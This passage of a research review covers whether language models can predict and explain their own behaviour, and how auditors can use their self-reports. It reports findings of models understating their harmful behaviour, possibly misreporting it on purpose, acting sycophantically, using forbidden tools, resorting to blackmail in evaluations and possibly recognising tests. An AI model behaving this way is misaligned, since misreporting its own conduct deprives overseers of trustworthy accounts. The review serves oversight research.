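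3. Let the investigator edit the prompt, usually in 5 to 15 different ways. Collect new responses to each version and measure how the behaviour rate changes.
4. Have a judging model score how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and drop the weakly supported cases.

CHIVE used counterfactual edits to trace Gemma 3 27B's mistake about randomNum(max, min) to the parameter names. The model made the mistake 87 percent of the time with the original names, about 57 percent with "upper" and "lower", about 20 percent with "range" and "offset", and almost never with "a" and "b". Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters did lowered the rate only from 87 to 73 percent.

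Each experiment becomes a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and CHIVE discards anything in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought them worth testing, so a model can't succeed just by rejecting implausible ones. The wide gap between the thresholds reduces labelling errors, but the training data used only 10 responses per version to save money. With so few, the standard error of a difference can reach 22 points, so some training labels are probably wrong.

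Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 of these claims, drawn from investigations by Claude Opus that cost roughly $26,000. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B trained on about 40,000 claims from its investigations of itself. Self-investigation is more realistic for a leading model, since there may be no stronger model to investigate it.

### What the training on claims achieved

Neither model had trained on hints, but both got better at recognising when a hint had influenced them. The hint had changed the model's answer in half of the test cases, and in the rest the model would have given the same answer without it. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations and answered the same questions.

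| Who answered | User's opinion: influence recognised | User's opinion: false alarms | Exam cue: influence recognised | Exam cue: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
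| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model answered "yes" to nearly everything. Afterwards it distinguished the cases fairly well, though it still raised many false alarms about exam cues. The large model still seldom reported being influenced. It missed 89 percent of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its verdict, so an auditor could place little reliance on a "no" from this model. The probabilities behind its answers separated the cases better than the answers did, so a lower threshold for "yes" would help.

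Both models also improved on new CHIVE claims. Some came from the same kinds of conversation as the training data, and others came from PETRI, a tool that puts models through simulated scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The usual score for such predictions is the chance that the predictor gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On every set of claims, the trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus, which means training made each model about as good at predicting itself as a capable outsider who reads the conversation.

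Results were mixed when the models had to explain their behaviour in their own words. For this test, they trained on CHIVE's full reports, which list the causes of a behaviour and the experiments that support them. When asked to explain an answer, the large model correctly said whether the cue had influenced it 68 percent of the time, up from 59 percent, but the small model didn't improve. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the models confidently named specific edits and were often wrong. Writing an explanation is harder than judging a yes/no claim because the model has to find a candidate cause that the claim would already contain.

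### Self-training against cross-training

*Would this change your answer?* ran a cross-prediction test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model was trained on 23,944 claims about itself, and a separate copy of it was trained on the same number of claims about the other model. Each copy predicted the other model's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own.

Li and colleagues had found a large advantage with a similar pair in their hint experiment. Qwen explained itself correctly 83.4 percent of the time, while Llama, trained on the same data about Qwen, did so 58.1 percent of the time. The difference may arise because such advantages are fragile. Binder and colleagues found none for predicting whether a hint would influence an answer, though they tested a different pair of models. Another possibility is that CHIVE's claims are so varied that both models were still learning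 Qwen's general habits, and an advantage would appear only with more data. Neither explanation has direct support yet.

Some of the advantage Li and colleagues found may come from similarity between models. They also trained models to describe the kinds of text that activate particular features (patterns of internal activity) in Llama-3.1-8B. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, described these features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse, even with extra training to translate between the two models' activations.

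Given the CHIVE result, an engineer who only wants correct predictions can train a separate model to make them and leave the working model unchanged. If the working model must predict its own behaviour, a penalty on behavioural change is still useful. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on CHIVE claims with such a penalty behaved almost exactly as before on ordinary prompts. The penalty did not improve its predictions, but developers could add this training at the very end without disturbing the behaviour they had already tuned.

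### Training the reasoning that comes before an answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors often read it for signs of trouble. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* presents a way to make this reasoning more informative. A second model reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts how the first model would answer if a cue were removed from the question. Reasoning that leads to a correct prediction becomes a good example. If the prediction is wrong, the first model has up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence. Training then makes the good examples more likely and the misleading originals less likely.

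The method makes a model disclose its sycophancy but doesn't remove it. In one example, a user asks whether she was wrong to eat the last donut after her husband said he was saving it, and adds that she thinks she wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with her without indicating that her opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate, stated that it would adjust its response to fit her view, and then gave the same answer as before.

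With cues, the main score rose by about 35 points on exam questions. This score combines the share of influenced cases that the observer correctly identifies with the share of uninfluenced cases it correctly rules out. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced cases identified rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent.

The method helped much less with general questions, such as the original question with "most" changed to "least". Observers' accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of four datasets the improvement came from more predictable answers, not from better reasoning. Training on cues did not help with general questions, nor did training on general questions help with cues. The method also worked poorly for cues against an answer, raising the score only from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for cues in favour of one.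 A model can perhaps learn a standard admission that fits most persuasive cues, but no standard phrase would help an observer with a general question.

### Self-consistency as a training goal

Pres and colleagues argue that training a model to explain itself is one case of a broader goal. Developers normally score each response separately, but sycophancy and false self-explanations become visible only when someone compares several responses. Pres and colleagues therefore propose adding a term to ordinary training that scores related responses together. In one version, training maximises

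*J*(θ) + λ E[φ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ)],

where *J* is the ordinary objective, θ stands for the model's weights, and φ is 0 if the responses *y* to the inputs *x* are consistent and −1 if they are not. For a self-explanation, one of the responses describes the others.

Training can remove an inconsistency by changing the description to fit the behaviour or by changing the behaviour to fit the description. Pres and colleagues call these self-description and self-alignment, and they see uses for both. The difference matters for an audit. Suppose the expense agent reports that it never approves claims without a receipt, but it approves them when they mention Lisbon. The auditor needs the report to change so that the fault becomes visible. If training changes the behaviour instead, the fault may disappear without anyone learning that it affected last year's claims. The penalty that Guo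 and colleagues used pushes training towards correcting the description.

A model can also be perfectly consistent but useless, like an expense agent that escalates every claim and correctly reports that no edit would change its decision. To address this, Pres and colleagues suggest combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpful answers, or limiting how much training can change the model. They also accept that consistency may hurt performance when an answer should depend on context.

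Critics may object that the proposal only moves the difficulty into the definition of φ. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two responses are consistent is easier than producing consistent ones. This reply is convincing for hints, where a program can compare two letters, but less so for free-form explanations, where a judge must first decide what the explanation implies about other inputs.

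### Choices for a trainer and signs of failure

The training cases need enough examples of every outcome. In the refusal task, a description of the user almost never turned compliance into refusal, so the model had few examples of that change and never learned to predict it. A good overall score can hide such a gap, so a trainer should check the score for each kind of change separately. Cheah and colleagues trained on equal numbers of influential and irrelevant insertions, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would earn only half the reward.

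Cheah and colleagues first trained two models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between their answers and the truth rose to about 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 for Qwen3-8B. But when asked to explain their decisions, the models often gave a generic statement that the word had no effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded them for mentioning a word exactly when it mattered raised the correlation between whether they mentioned a word and whether it influenced them to 0.54 and 0.40, respectively. Someone who reads only a model's explanations won't learn what caused a decision if the model reveals the cause only when asked directly.

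**Rewriting or reinforcement learning.** For reasoning about cues, rewriting bad examples reached a score of 78 in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours. On cues absent from training, rewriting scored 81 and reinforcement learning about 67. Rewriting works less often on general questions, so the researchers also sampled many attempts for those. A change in length is a warning sign with reinforcement learning. The training lengthened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning from 137 to 187 words, whereas Cheah and colleagues' models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they detected no influence. Short explanations are less likely to contain a false mention but can omit context that a supervisor needs.

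If explanations match the original model better than the trained one, the penalty for changing behaviour is probably too weak or the labels too inaccurate. A trainer can check this only by rerunning the trained model with and without the cue. Small add-on weights take less compute to train than the whole model, but they can produce explanations that match the original model better even when behaviour drifts little. In the hint task, Guo and colleagues found that explanations matched the trained model better only when the add-on was fairly large. Other abilities need checking too. Most test scores stayed within about 2 points of the original model's, but a model trained on refusals and web text lost about 5 points on mathematical word problems and nearly 7 on a test of truthfulness.

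**The range of causes.** Success on familiar cues is weak evidence of success on others. When Cheah and colleagues trained Llama on inserted words and tested it on users' opinions, the correlation was only 0.18, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. A trainer should keep at least one kind of cause entirely out of training, preferably including some causes that count against an answer. If accuracy drops sharply on the held-out causes, the model has learned to report the cues it was trained on, and its failure to mention any other cause is little reason to think that cause had no effect.

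## Testing whether an answer draws on self-knowledge

A language model can predict its own behaviour correctly from general information about how AI systems usually behave. Its training text contains a lot about AI assistants, and assistants often act alike. Researchers test whether an answer draws on information specific to the model by asking about AI systems in general, or by asking a different model to make the prediction, and checking whether the predictions get worse.

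### A good score that proves little

In a hypothetical example, an engineer wants to know how often a language model that reviews expense claims approves those without receipts. The engineer measures its approval rate on 100 claims of each of five kinds and asks the model to predict these rates. The engineer then asks it to predict the rates for "capable AI agents in general".

| Kind of claim | Measured rate | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
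|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Taxi | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Conference fee | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Meal | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Hotel | 10% | 0% | 20% |

The usual score for such predictions is the correlation

*r* = Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √( Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)² ),

where *p*ᵢ is the predicted rate for one kind of claim, *y*ᵢ is the measured rate, and *p̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the measured rates, and 0 if there is no such relationship. The model's predictions about itself score 1,200/√(1,000 × 2,280), or 0.79.

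The engineer also scores the general answers and gets the same correlation, 0.79, so the score doesn't show self-knowledge. Each general answer is 20 points higher than the matching answer about the model, and adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change the correlation. The model could have shown self-knowledge by predicting that it approves conference fees as often as taxis, which it does, but both sets of answers put conference fees well below taxis.

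Measurement noise also affects the score. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect predictor could expect, and it equals the square root of the share of variance in the measured rates that is not due to noise. Here the total variance is about 0.057 and noise contributes about 0.002, so the ceiling is √(0.055/0.057), or 0.98. If the same rates came from only 20 claims of each kind, the ceiling would be about 0.91. Dividing a score by its ceiling shows how close the predictor came to the score expected of a perfect one.

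### Nine evaluations and fifteen ways to predict them

Blandfort and Pawar applied these controls to twelve model configurations: six small and medium-sized models, and three models tested both with and without reasoning (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro).

Five of the nine evaluations used short exchanges or single decisions. They measured demographic bias in decisions such as loans, accuracy on exam questions, and whether the model would give up a correct answer under pushback, choose a wrong exam answer because it earned more points, or lie under pressure from an instruction. In the other four, the model acted as an agent. Two measured how often it broke an airline's rules for an insistent customer and how often it transferred that customer to a person. Another measured whether it used a forbidden tool under mounting pressure, and the last measured whether it resorted to acts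 such as blackmail when its goals were threatened.

Each evaluation had between 7 and 33 test conditions, such as exam subjects, and each condition had a measured rate. Blandfort and Pawar chose each method's settings on separate conditions and wrote down their main expectations. They then scored the test conditions once. The table shows the average correlation for all fifteen methods.

| Information used | Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
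|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Description of the situation | The model, weighing two of its values | 0.09 |
| Description of the situation | The model, choosing which of two situations would more often lead it to act | 0.22 |
| Description of the situation | Other models, about themselves | 0.10 |
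| The model's rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The same rates as one block of text | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.30 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
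| The exact test items | The model, choosing between two items | 0.22 |
| Newly written scenarios | Running the model on them | 0.14 |
| New scenarios written with the test items in view | Running the model on them | 0.11 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average | 0.53 |

When models had only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. Many predictions flatly denied the behavior. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give up a correct answer 0 percent of the time in every exam subject. Predictions improved when models saw the exact items, but the typical score was still only 27 percent of its ceiling.

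The question about AI agents in general did at least as well as the question about the model itself. With the exact items, the self-question scored 0.03 lower (95 percent interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher), so any advantage it has is probably very small.

Other models' answers about themselves did better still, at 0.35, though some of that lead may come from averaging, which cancels out individual mistakes. A fairer comparison is to score each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. On average, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

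Other models' measured behaviour was the best predictor of the target model's behaviour, though it required running those models. It is mainly useful for showing how much of the target's behaviour is specific to that model. If *r* is the correlation between the other models' behaviour and the target's, and *c* is the noise ceiling, the model-specific share of the measurable variation is 1 − (*r*/*c*)².

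The airline evaluations are among the most informative because this share was large there, whereas it was tiny for exam accuracy. In these evaluations, asking about the model itself scored higher than asking the general question, with 0.11 versus −0.09 for rule-breaking and 0.22 versus 0.02 for transferring the customer to a person. But other models' answers about themselves scored 0.24 and 0.21, so the advantage over the general question isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

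### Weaknesses of the controls

A model might answer a general question by imagining what it would do itself. Self-knowledge would then raise the score on the general question, and the control would fail to detect it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by rewriting the descriptions so that "you" no longer appeared before the question. With the exact items, the self-question scored 0.37 and the general one 0.38, so the wording made little difference.

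However, changing the wording may not be enough. When the researchers asked models to predict a named model's exam results, the answers fitted the answering model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading a question probably starts the same processing whoever the question is about. The exam finding was an early result, and the related advantage on exam questions largely disappeared in the final test. Still, an engineer should use the general question together with other models' answers, which can't draw on the target model's processing.

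The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 has a different weakness, since Sonnet may be better at reading a record of behaviour. To check, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read every model's record. On average, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they predicted another model's, with scores of 0.24 and 0.25 respectively.

One result is consistent with some self-knowledge. When models predicted their own behaviour from the exact items, their predictions still had a small correlation (0.12) with that behaviour after controlling for other models' measured behaviour. But this correlation also includes anything general in the items that the other models' average missed.

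### The flattering bias

Correlation ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall. In the invented example, the model's predictions about itself were 28 points too low on average, and its general answers were 8 points too low. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar difference on the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour. Models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, models predicted higher rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, but they had already predicted that models would understate their rates.

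Models most understated their use of a forbidden tool under pressure, by 42 points. More explicit descriptions of bad behaviour could make models deny it more strongly. One Gemini model predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring exam answer 75 percent of the time, but 0 percent when the description referred to this as choosing a wrong answer for points.

Models might know how often they show a sensitive behaviour but avoid admitting it. To make admission easier, Blandfort and Pawar asked six models only how many behaviours on a list they would show, then compared the counts for lists with and without the sensitive one. These answers did not correlate with behaviour on the four evaluations tested. This is some evidence that the models lacked the knowledge, but it can't rule out deliberate misreporting.

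Asking a model about AI agents in general, rather than about itself, reduces the bias but doesn't make the predictions more accurate overall. When the model was given only a description, the average error was 25 points for self-predictions and 27 for general ones. For choosing exam answers to gain marks, the general predictions were 31 points too high, while the self-predictions were only 2 points too low. The general question is useful to an auditor mainly because its errors are less consistently reassuring.

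### Larger models and further training

On the four evaluations suitable for comparing small and frontier models, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Across the twelve entries, those with better exam results tended to have better self-reports, but this could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.12). For two of the three frontier models, reasoning improved both predictions from the exact items and answers about AI agents in general.

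Some frontier models never misbehaved on certain evaluations, so there was no misbehaviour to predict. Blandfort and Pawar had no way to tell whether these models were safer or had recognised the tests.

They also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict how much more often they endorsed a behaviour when this meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This tendency varies a lot between models, so general knowledge is not much help in predicting it. All four became far better at predicting it in categories they had not seen in training, but the training also changed the tendency, by 0.27 on average for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.05 for Gemma 4 31B. Llama's predictions after training partly described its behaviour from before. Guo and colleagues reduced this same problem by penalising changes in behaviour.

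The training also improved the models' self-reports about demographic bias, which it had not covered. For Gemma, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose by 0.41. But the correlation for predictions based on other models' behaviour also rose by 0.12, even though these were made without asking Gemma anything. Gemma had become more typical and therefore easier to predict. The remaining gain of 0.29 may be specific to Gemma, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for the other three models. This is the study's best sign that training can teach self-knowledge, but the gains did not carry over broadly to other evaluations or to predictions from the exact items.

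### What counts as introspection

Some of the disagreement about these results is over what introspection means. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) responds to a "lightweight" definition by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan. Under that definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description.

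Song and colleagues object with the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly says they have a fever. The fever caused the report, so the report meets the definition, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. By contrast, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that people can know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour.

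Song and colleagues therefore define introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The outsider must have no special knowledge of the situation.

Lindsey prefers this definition to the lightweight one but adds conditions. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register something about the state before reporting it. A model pushed towards the word "love" would not meet this condition if it said "I am thinking about love" just because "love" had become the most likely next word.

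Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number passes a threshold could be very reliable without representing its own states in the sense they require.

Song and colleagues' definition is probably the most useful for auditing an agent, because it depends on whether questioning the agent provides anything an outside observer couldn't. If the auditor only needs a correct answer, the lightweight definition may be enough. The stricter condition matters more for claims about minds, since a reliable alarm would help an auditor even if it didn't represent anything.

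### Grammar judgments and sampling temperature

The comparison with an outsider is hardest when the outsider is nearly identical to the model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* used 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Take two sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". Record which one the model gives a higher probability and by how much.
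2. Ask the model which sentence is better English, and measure how strongly it favours each answer.
3. Across many pairs of sentences, correlate each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model.
4. Check whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than the similarity between models would predict.

The main test used 294 pairs of sentences on which models disagreed. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's answers did not match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched the probabilities of a near-identical model. The models answered most grammar questions correctly, so they had understood the task. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, had the same result, even with random strings of words for which there was no right answer.

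This is a strong test because comparison with a near-identical model rules out most other explanations for an advantage. But it covers only open models without special training, and a model may judge grammar differently from how it assigns probabilities.

Song and colleagues tested whether models could report their own temperature. Comsa and Shanahan had asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

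The researchers then had each model judge the temperature used to generate sentences, some its own and some written by other models. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were, and none did better than chance. This failure is unsurprising because software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the model's only evidence is the text, which anyone can read. The result is a good reason not to treat a plausible self-report as introspection, but it is little evidence about whether models can report what happens inside the network.

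### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested reports about internal states more directly by changing the states. The method, concept injection, has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it about a word, such as "bread". Subtract its average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern that stands for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into it and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
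3. On some trials, add the pattern to the activations in one layer while the model answers.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought and identifies the concept before it has written the word.

The last condition prevents the model from working out the concept by reading its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most successful models, passed about 20 percent of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one.

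The model often failed to notice a weak injection, while a very strong one produced confused or garbled text. In one case, the injected concept was the ocean, and the model denied detecting anything but then wrote that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Models without the final stages of training raised many false alarms and could not tell injected trials from ordinary ones.

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answered "no", and it did not say "yes" more often. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a test by Godet in which injections shifted Mistral-22B towards "yes" about equally on introspective and unrelated questions.

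Lindsey also told Opus 4.1 that it could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. This removed any incentive to claim a detection just to mention the concept, and the model still succeeded on 18 percent of trials. But when Lindsey didn't mention injections and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the matching concept before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant the word, sometimes with an invented reason. Injecting the concept afterward did not have this effect. The model apparently consulted a record of its earlier activity, but an outsider could use the same method to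 make it claim a choice it never made.

### Whether cues in the input explain the results

Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In the first, a model sees sentences with labels that researchers have calculated from its activations, then predicts the labels for new sentences. Earlier researchers took success as a sign that the model could monitor its own activity.

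Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words' representations before the model's layers had processed them. It predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In one test, a model had to predict how strongly it favoured a known fact when the prompt contradicted it, choosing from three levels. Gemma 3 27B was right 48 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a classifier that saw only two names from the question. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama 3.1 did little better than always guessing the most common label.

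In the original experiments, the input alone was enough to predict the labels, so a model's success did not show that it had used its internal states, although it could have.

The second kind of experiment was concept injection. Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injection requires privileged access, because the injection doesn't appear in the text, but they argue that the model may detect only that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt said the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had detected real injections, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when given a third option for manipulation through the prompt, the models could not reliably distinguish it from injection.

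Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, likewise found that large open models could detect that a concept had been injected without reliably identifying which one. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. Lederman and Mahowald count this as introspection and argue that it fits leading theories in philosophy and psychology.

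### Evidence from inside the network

The best reply to the sceptics comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. In the layers just after the injection, many features each respond weakly to a disturbance in a particular direction. Together they suppress a group of "gate" features that normally make the model answer "no". When the researchers returned the most important gates to their usual activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

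For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, adding the difference between the two patterns and adding its opposite both caused a detection in 23.3 percent of cases. This counts against the idea that some concepts simply push the model towards "yes", because if only one direction mattered, a pattern and its opposite could not both cause a detection.

Tests that use standard prompts may also underestimate what models can detect, because training often teaches models to refuse certain requests and to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusal, detection of a weaker injection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Training a small addition to the network raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms.

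Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported 0.3 percent of the injections by default, although its internal activity showed signs of them. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its reports carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits about which of nine concepts had been injected, so it detected something about the content, though far from perfectly.

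The sceptics can reply that these results describe a good anomaly detector. The circuit in Gemma responds to many kinds of disturbance, and nothing in it clearly represents the thought "my activations were altered". Singh and colleagues say settling the question will require evidence of a separate second-order process, and they regard the work on Gemma as a first step.

Evidence from both sides supports the conclusion that some models can report disturbances that a reader of the conversation couldn't see. This ability could help detect tampering, but it doesn't mean a model can explain why it escalated an ordinary claim or predict how often it would approve one without a receipt.

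### Why the studies disagree

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. The conditions differ greatly between studies.

One difference between the studies is the task. Binder and colleagues found an advantage in predicting a simple property of one short answer, a property the model may compute while reading the question. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. They suggest that no single run of the network contains such a rate, so the model must rely on what it has learned about AI systems. Concept-injection experiments test a model's reports of a disturbance that is, or recently was, present in the network. Success on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of success on another.

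Training also affects the results, so two research groups can get opposite results from models of similar ability. Binder and colleagues trained their models in self-prediction, whereas the grammar experiment used models without such training. Even ordinary training affects whether a model can detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that OLMo 3.1 32B could not tell injected trials from others after learning to imitate good answers, but began to do so after learning from pairs of better and worse answers.

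The choice of comparison model can also create or remove an advantage. Binder and colleagues compared Llama with GPT-4o, which differs from it in many ways, and a close relative of Llama might have predicted Llama better than GPT-4o did. But similarity between models doesn't explain every disagreement between studies, because Li and colleagues and *Would this change your answer?* reached opposite results with much the same pair of models.

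The result also depends on what information the outsider has. When Mayne and colleagues compared explanations, the other models had no record of the target model's behaviour. A stricter test would give a model and a near-identical one the same record of the first model's behaviour, then ask both about situations in which the two act differently.

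## Using self-explanations in monitoring and audits

An auditor can use an agent's answers about itself without knowing whether they come from self-knowledge, as long as the auditor can check them some other way. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. An agent's account of itself can help with all three, mainly by suggesting what to test.

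### An audit step by step

For an agent that the auditor can rerun, the earlier methods combine into one procedure:

1. State the behaviour as a yes/no question about a single run, such as "Did the agent approve a claim that had no receipt?"
2. Run the agent in the situation many times and measure the behaviour rate.
3. Collect possible causes from the log, from people who know the system, and from the agent's own account.
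4. Change one possible cause at a time and measure the rate again with new runs.
5. If a change stops the behaviour, add the suspected cause to other situations and check whether the behaviour appears there.

Suppose a language model that reviews expense claims has approved a taxi claim without a receipt. The auditor reruns the claim 30 times, and the model approves it 28 times. When asked why, it answers that the amount was small. The auditor makes the amount much larger, and the model still approves the claim 27 times out of 30, so the amount can't be the main cause. The auditor then asks what else in the claim might have mattered, and the model names the date, the employee's seniority and the office. Changing the date or the seniority has no effect, but changing the office from Lisbon to Madrid cuts the approvals to 2 out of 30. Finally, the auditor adds "Lisbon office" to 20 other claims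 without receipts that the model had escalated, and the model approves 18 of them. The model's first explanation was false, and two of the three factors it named next were irrelevant, but the third led the auditor to the cause.

Step 2 comes before any questions because a model's estimate of its own behaviour can be biased in the opposite direction from its actual decisions. In one scholarship decision tested by Christian and Mazor, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants. When they asked it to estimate what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender or race, its answers favoured female applicants by a wider margin.

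Changing one thing at a time matters because an edit that changes two things can't show which of them had the effect. *Would this change your answer?* excluded such edits from its evaluation data, along with behaviour that shifts after almost any rewording, such as the name of a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna. An auditor who sees a behaviour flip after each of several unrelated edits should suspect this instability before looking for a deeper cause. If no single edit has an effect, the next step is to try pairs of edits.

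Testing a self-explanation is cheap when the conversation is short. A complete investigation by CHIVE, a program that searches for unexpected behaviour and tests its causes, cost about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus as the investigator. Successful investigations with cheaper models cost less than a tenth of that. At these prices, an auditor has little reason to accept an explanation of a short exchange without testing it.

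### Choosing the question

A forward question suits an auditor who already has particular situations in mind, because the auditor can check each answer with a set of reruns. A reverse question is more useful when the auditor doesn't know which situations to examine. The auditor should treat the answer to a reverse question as a list of things to try, since no number of runs can show that the list is complete.

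When asking about a real case, the auditor can leave the question open ("Why did you approve this?") or name a possible cause ("Would you have approved it if it had come from Madrid?"). Models trained on CHIVE's experiments became much better at answering questions that name a cause, but results on open questions were weaker and mixed. Only an open question, though, can bring up a cause the auditor hasn't thought of.

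It is also worth asking the model about both itself and AI agents in general, because models tend to describe themselves too favorably. If the answers differ, the auditor can test the less favorable one first. If they agree, the auditor has probably learned what the model believes about AI agents, which may or may not be true of this model.

Asking for a rate gives the auditor a number to compare with an acceptable level of risk. A forced choice, such as "In which of these two situations would you more often approve a claim without a receipt?", only ranks the situations. The ranking is enough to decide which situations to test first, and a model can answer without admitting to a specific rate of bad behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, forced choices predicted behaviour better than stated rates when models had only a description of the situation, but not when they saw the exact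 test items. An auditor who can show the model the actual inputs might therefore as well ask for rates. Blandfort and Pawar presented each forced-choice pair in both orders to keep a preference for the first option from distorting the result.

### When asking is worth it

Asking an agent what it would do is most useful when a rerun would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Suppose the expense agent closes the company's accounts at the end of each month, which takes a day and sends real payments. An auditor can't run this 30 times to see how often the agent pays a claim twice, but can ask the agent about it in a minute.

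Asking the model is also useful because the cause may be something nobody would think to test. CHIVE found many such causes. In one conversation, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed this to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. In another, a model invented a file name because its instructions told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing.

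An investigator that could read many responses and run experiments found these causes, so the findings aren't evidence that the models could have named the causes themselves. There is little evidence so far that models are good at identifying unexpected causes of their own behavior. The reason to ask them anyway is that an auditor who can rerun the model can rule out a wrong suggestion with a few reruns.

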